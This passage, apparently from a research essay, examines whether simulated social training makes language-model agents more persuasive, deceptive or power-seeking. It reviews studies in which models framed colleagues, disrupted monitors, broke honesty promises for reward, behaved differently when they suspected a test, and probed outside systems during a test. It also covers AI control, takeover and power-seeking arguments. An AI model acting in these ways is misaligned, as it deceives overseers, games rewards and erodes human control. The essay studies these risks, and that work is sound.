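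Zhang and colleagues collected 178 outside ratings of complete games. The average score for strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38 out of 5. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, and the difference was not statistically significant in the matched comparison. The paper describes the raters as people but also mentions an "evaluator model family", so a language model may have provided some of the ratings. The raters read finished games, including the agents' private reasoning, but did not play, so the agents never tried to persuade them.

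### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Length of an episode | Reward | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | 8 billion | One message | Preference of 20 simulated people | Yes for sales pitches, no for elections and social media |
| Sinha and colleagues | 4 billion | About 9 moves | Behaviour labelled desirable or undesirable | None |
| Hua and colleagues | 4 billion | About 3 to 5 turns in most settings | Value of the final deal, calculated by formula | None reported |
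| Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 14 billion | One speech to one complete game | Win or loss, or correct guesses and changed votes | Ratings of finished games only |

All the trained models were small by 2026 standards. Larger models might learn more from the same training, or they might start out so capable that they have less to gain. Without this training, GPT-5.5 already bargained better than Hua and colleagues' specialist models in five of the six settings.

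Practice in simulation can clearly make small models better at influencing other language models. The only evidence that it also improves their influence over people is one experiment with short sales pitches, in which almost all of the improvement carried over.

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret because the deception arose in different ways. The Red agents in New York and the Minion in Werewolf had goals that required misleading others, so any improvement was in skill at an assigned task. Hua and colleagues' buyer seems to have picked up its invented comparisons from examples. El and Zou instructed their models to stick to the facts, so the increase in Qwen's invented numbers is better evidence that the model became more inclined to deceive. The clearest case is Williams and colleagues' assistants, which learned whom to deceive without being assigned a victim. Whether such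 habits spread to other tasks is a separate question.

### From winning an exchange to keeping power

None of these agents could carry what it won into the next episode. A negotiator that saved $85 couldn't invest it, and an agent that wrote for a candidate gained no office. Werewolf comes closest to letting agents accumulate influence, because a player can earn trust on the first day and use it on the third, but that trust disappears when the game ends. The rewards therefore gave the agents little reason to seek power.

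The simulated people also had little time to respond. Customers did not return products, sellers did not share information with each other, and voters did not discover after the election that a number was false. Over a longer period, such reactions could leave an agent worse off for having lied. They could also teach it to lie more carefully, as some of Williams and colleagues' assistants did when a judge filtered their training data.

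Suppose an agent needs 20 people to agree, one after another, and a single refusal ends the attempt. If each person agrees independently with a probability of 50%, the agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises that probability to 56%, roughly the share of choices that trained pitches won in El and Zou's test, the agent succeeds about once in 109,000 attempts. This small advantage in persuasion makes success almost ten times as likely, but success is still far too rare to learn from.

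Other ways to gain influence don't require an agent to succeed many times in a row. A company that sends a million sales pitches benefits from every additional customer, and an election can be decided by a few percentage points. Here an agent doesn't need a long-term strategy, because its operator can repeat a short exchange many times and accumulate the gains. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

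## Whether skill and motive carry over to the real world

When an agent has practised taking control of a simulated institution, nobody can test what it learned on a real one. Forecasts of how it would act outside the simulation therefore rely on reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of behaviour.

### Learning from a world that is wrong

Suppose a simulated candle company rewards an agent whenever the finance director lets it pay suppliers. The agent can propose that a second person approve each payment, or it can demand sole control. A real director would almost always refuse the demand, but the simulated one usually gives in. The agent learns nothing useful about finance directors this way, but its inclinations may still change. The argument for this has three premises:

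1. A simulator can teach the skill of gaining power only if it is right about which moves work.
2. A simulator can strengthen the inclination to try simply by rewarding attempts.
3. An inclination that training has strengthened carries over to real situations.

If all three hold, a world too inaccurate to teach competence could still make an agent more inclined to seek power.

The mathematics of training supports the second premise. Let x be the probability that the agent demands sole control, D the average reward for that demand, and S the average reward for proposing a second approver. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the log-odds of the demand, ln(x / (1 − x)), is proportional to

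x(1 − x)(D − S)

If the simulated director accepts the demand 80% of the time and the proposal 50% of the time, D − S is 0.3, and training makes the agent choose the demand more often until it does little else. The formula doesn't include how often a real director would accept the demand, which might be 2% of the time.

The formula also implies that reward changes rare behaviours slowly. The factor x(1 − x) is 0.25 at x = 50% but about 0.001 at x = 0.1%, so the same difference in reward changes the rarer behaviour's frequency 250 times more slowly. If earlier training has taught a model never to demand sole control, the simulation cannot reinforce such demands because they never occur.

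The first premise is too strict. The search agents in invented worlds showed that a simulator can be wrong about facts if it is right about the reactions the skill depends on. *AI Finds A Way* credits reinforcement learning with mastering strategic thinking, long-term planning and even negotiation in natural language, but the best-known examples are games with exact rules.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because the same behaviour in training can have different causes. The agent may have come to value control, in which case it would seek control at a real company even if nobody rewarded it. It may instead value a high score and have noticed that control brings one, in which case it would seek control only if it expected control to raise its score. Or it may have picked up a habit that only appears in situations resembling the simulation.

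### How far rewarded conduct spreads

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue outside their training environment. They trained 108 small agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, they placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

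The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although the agents had never had to choose between two objects during training. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward.

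A preference for control could persist through later training in the same way. It could also attach to a feature the designer didn't intend, such as getting approval quickly. But these agents were small image-processing networks that did one kind of task, so they are weak evidence about language models.

Experiments with cheating come closer to testing whether motives carry over. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models practised on programming problems whose automatic tests had three loopholes. In one version, the models had read about the loopholes in synthetic documents, but their instructions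 didn't mention the loopholes. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Gave misaligned answers about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

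Golechha et al. compared these models with others trained the same way but without the loopholes. Both Olmo models framed colleagues significantly more often after learning to cheat. A general desire for power should also have shown up in the other tests, but the model that framed a colleague most often was the least likely to disrupt a monitor. In another version of the experiment, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its overall misalignment score fell.

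Golechha and colleagues suspect that the effect was inconsistent partly because a model can memorize three loopholes. More varied loopholes might force it to learn a general habit of looking for them. A designer of simulated politics would need many different institutions to teach an agent skills that work in a new one, but if varied loopholes do have this effect, the same variety in institutions might turn a narrow habit of taking control into a general one.

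### Long episodes make power useful

Training can also favour power-seeking when the designer never intended to reward it. During pre-training, a model gets no credit for making later tokens easier to predict, so accumulating resources would do it no good. In reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for what happens afterwards. The total that counts for an action at step t is

return = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

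where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the candle company's agent can get access to the bank account through effort worth 5 points, and that access then saves it 2 points a month. With γ = 1, getting access loses the agent a net 1 point in a two-month episode but gains it 19 points in a twelve-month one. Long episodes therefore reward an agent for acquiring money, access and allies early, whatever its task. An agent trained on many long tasks may learn to do this as a general policy.

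Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, considers such an outcome possible but doesn't expect it by default. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that developers might train models on episodes of a week or a month at most. He argued that a model rewarded for deception over a week would most naturally learn to get a high score by the end of that week, while wanting to take over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He added that he knew of no argument that rules out models generalizing from short tasks to long ones.

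*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* illustrates the same point with an AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee. Taking over the world wouldn't help the AI do this if the takeover took longer than five minutes.

Simulated worlds weaken Shah's reply, because a week of computing can simulate many years. Vending-Bench 2 and *E-Commerce Bench* already test agents over a simulated year. An agent trained this way could earn reward in a simulated December for influence it acquired in January, even if the whole episode took a day.

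Nobody knows whether such an agent would also plan a year ahead in reality. It might instead learn to plan until the end of its task, however long that is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats how long the AI believes its episode lasts as a key question for takeover risk. An AI that regards its entire deployment as one episode may have plenty of time to benefit from taking control, while one that thinks its episode ends after a single small task has none.

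### Wanting a good score

The evidence that training makes models seek high scores is stronger than the evidence that it makes them seek power. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. A model that aims only to do what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in both cases.

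In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot had already broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty, but they did reveal that its honesty depended on what it predicted would earn reward. In a separate comparison by Højmark and colleagues, explicit training in reward hacking raised another model's average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

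*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, during training for capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task might be graded or supervised. According to OpenAI, this happened in games as well as in tests of alignment and capability. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period, according to a reply quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of the study.

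This suggests that the payments agent's motive depends on what it believes a grader wants. It would demand sole control if it believed the grader wanted that, and accept a second approver if it believed the opposite.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. It explains why agents with these motives may be less dangerous than agents that want power for its own sake. A developer can often satisfy a fitness-seeking agent easily by giving it the score it wants. Copies of the agent also have different interests, since each wants reward for its own task and might report another copy to get it. An agent that has to score well today can't hide its intentions for years, so its misconduct is likely to attract attention.

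These protections could fail. A copy that receives a very ambitious task might adopt a long-term goal and pass it on to other copies through shared memory. A sufficiently capable agent might conclude that taking control is the most reliable way to secure its score. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and the o3 results don't test either possibility. They do show that training can change which of two conflicting wishes a model follows, so it can change a model's inclinations as well as its skill.

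### Does almost every goal lead to power?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power, whatever they were trained to do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that faces an unfamiliar situation and can either shut down or continue. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which assigns a value to every possible state of the world, and that training picks this goal at random from all the goals that fit the agent's behaviour so far.

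Take a goal that favours shutdown because it gives the shutdown state a high value. Now swap that value with the value of a state to which the agent could keep returning. The agent never encountered either state in training, so the new goal fits its past behaviour equally well. But the new goal favours continuing, because the agent can collect the high value many times instead of once. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing, so the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least

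n / (n + 1)

With nine such states, the figure is 90%. The proof also requires the agent to give enough weight to later rewards and to be unable to return to any situation from its training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem of this type by Alexander Turner and colleagues. His first objection is that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. Power may be useful for many goals, but an agent with several goals won't necessarily pursue it at the expense of its other goals. He gives the example that more money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

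He also argues that counting goals leads to an implausible conclusion. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there and stay. Designers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, the number of available states is weak evidence of what it will do.

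The assumption that goals are chosen at random is also doubtful. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agents' preferences depended on striking features and on the order of training, which is partly why the researchers could predict them.

Thorstad further argues that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly stated goal in absurd ways. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no, giving the right moral reasons. But understanding human values doesn't guarantee acting on them. Højmark and colleagues' late snapshot sometimes broke its promise even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict.

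These objections work well against the claim that nearly any goal makes an agent dangerous, but less well for an agent trained in a world where taking control earned reward. Such training could weaken the kind of scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and we could predict that without a theorem about randomly chosen goals.

### When the agent recognizes the simulation

An agent might learn that seizing control is rewarded in simulations and behave differently everywhere else. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that bad conduct can depend closely on cues from the training context. They trained GPT-4o to imitate recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for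 a road trip.

Another version of GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. Its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0% when it was instructed to answer in a template that looked like code. With the same template, a version trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. These models learned by imitating examples, so the rates may differ for models trained with reinforcement learning.

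For the payments agent, the cue might be an email from a finance director or a form requesting account access, both of which also exist in real companies. A habit tied to features of a simulation may therefore also appear outside simulations, and an ordinary safety interview might not reveal it.

A designer could tell the agent that it is playing a game in which intrigue is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues studied similar instructions that present misconduct as acceptable during training. These instructions prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but later prompts of a similar form could still trigger misconduct, even if they had the opposite meaning. The online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* suggests that models sometimes give themselves similar permission by deciding that the developers wanted the bad action. This might explain why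 some of them don't become more broadly malicious.

Several measurements show that models can recognize artificial situations, although they measure different things:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental OpenAI model, early and late in training | Awareness of being tested | 2% and 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness of a test | 2.3% |
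| GPT-5.5 snapshot | Samples in which it voiced suspicion of an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples in which it voiced suspicion of an alignment test | 16% |

The figures for the experimental model come from *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), those for Claude from IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, and those for the two GPT models from Forkast. Opus 4.6's predecessor recognized 72% of tests and disclosed its awareness 11% of the time. Opus 4.6 recognized more tests but disclosed its awareness less often. So a model that voices suspicion less often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did compared with GPT-5.5, hasn't necessarily become easier to fool. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished test prompts from real ones by applying a simple statistical classifier to a Llama model's internal activity, so a model can carry this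 information without putting it into words.

Language models that play people probably make recognition easier, because they tend to write longer and politer messages than real people do.

Knowing that an agent can recognise a test still doesn't tell us how it will act elsewhere. It may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If suspicion does change its behaviour, how it changes depends on what the agent thinks the testers want. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model that had learned to cheat, which misbehaved less when its instructions mentioned an evaluation. The same instructions increased misbehaviour in a model that had not learned to cheat. Both changes were small, and Golechha and colleagues tested only two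 models. An agent trained in a simulation that rewarded control might demand more control when it suspected a test, because it would expect the grader to approve.

An agent can also mistake reality for a simulation. If it handled a million real tasks and mistook only 1% for simulations, it would apply its simulation habits to 10,000 of them. An agent in a test can also act on systems outside it. The UK AISI describes a model that kept trying to cheat in an accidentally unsolvable cybersecurity test, and ran code on an outside internet service to reach the institute's systems.

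Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed the severity of misconduct it later found. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including one with no permitted solution. Such tests measure what an agent does when honest work fails, which is more informative than asking whether it thinks it is being watched.

### What simulated practice would add to misuse

When a person wants to use an agent to gain power, that person supplies the motive, and the agent only has to be willing and able to help. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and so can't be used to predict what their designs will lead to. In cases of misuse, the designer's intention is known, and the case for concern doesn't depend on an accidental desire for power or a theorem about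 it.

A capable model already has a good deal of strategic knowledge from pre-training. Simulated practice would have to improve on what it can already do, which is much harder than improving the small negotiating models in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

Later alignment training may hide part of this knowledge. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how well 120 pairs of models, before and after alignment training, predict people's choices in four families of strategic games. It argues that alignment pushes models towards describing how people should act instead of how they do. It also points out that a perfect player may predict people badly, because people regularly depart from perfect play. An agent that practised only against aligned language models could therefore learn to deal with opponents more reasonable than most people.

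Practice could still teach an agent skills that reading does not, such as keeping a secret over a long negotiation, recovering from a failed approach and choosing the right moment to act. These skills are most useful to an operator who can test them on real people, as a sales company can. Someone planning to take over an institution would have few chances to test them, and each test might reveal the plan.

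Real digital tasks avoid many of these problems. An agent that practises programming or data analysis works with the same tools it will use later, and code can check many of the results. Such tasks can also teach skills that bring real resources, such as earning money online or managing computer systems. Someone who wants to misuse an agent may find these skills more valuable than those learned in a simulated boardroom struggle.

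The evidence for this comparison is indirect. Real practice worked better than simulated practice for Yang and colleagues' data-science agent but not for Li, Inan and colleagues' office agent, and neither experiment involved gaining power. Real digital tasks also provide little practice against people who suspect the agent and adapt to it. Simulated people are supposed to provide that practice, but so far they do it poorly.

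Ordinary digital training also affects an agent's motives. A developer who avoided every simulation of politics could still end up with an agent that breaks promises to raise its score, as the late o3 snapshot did.

Redwood Research warns that such an agent would also be easy to recruit, because people trying to take power could offer it high scores with little effort. The same trait gives developers some leverage, because a score-seeking agent should respond quickly to a change in what earns reward. A small amount of careful training, or even an honest description of the new reward, might redirect it. This works only while the agent trusts its developers' descriptions, and only for conduct that they can check.
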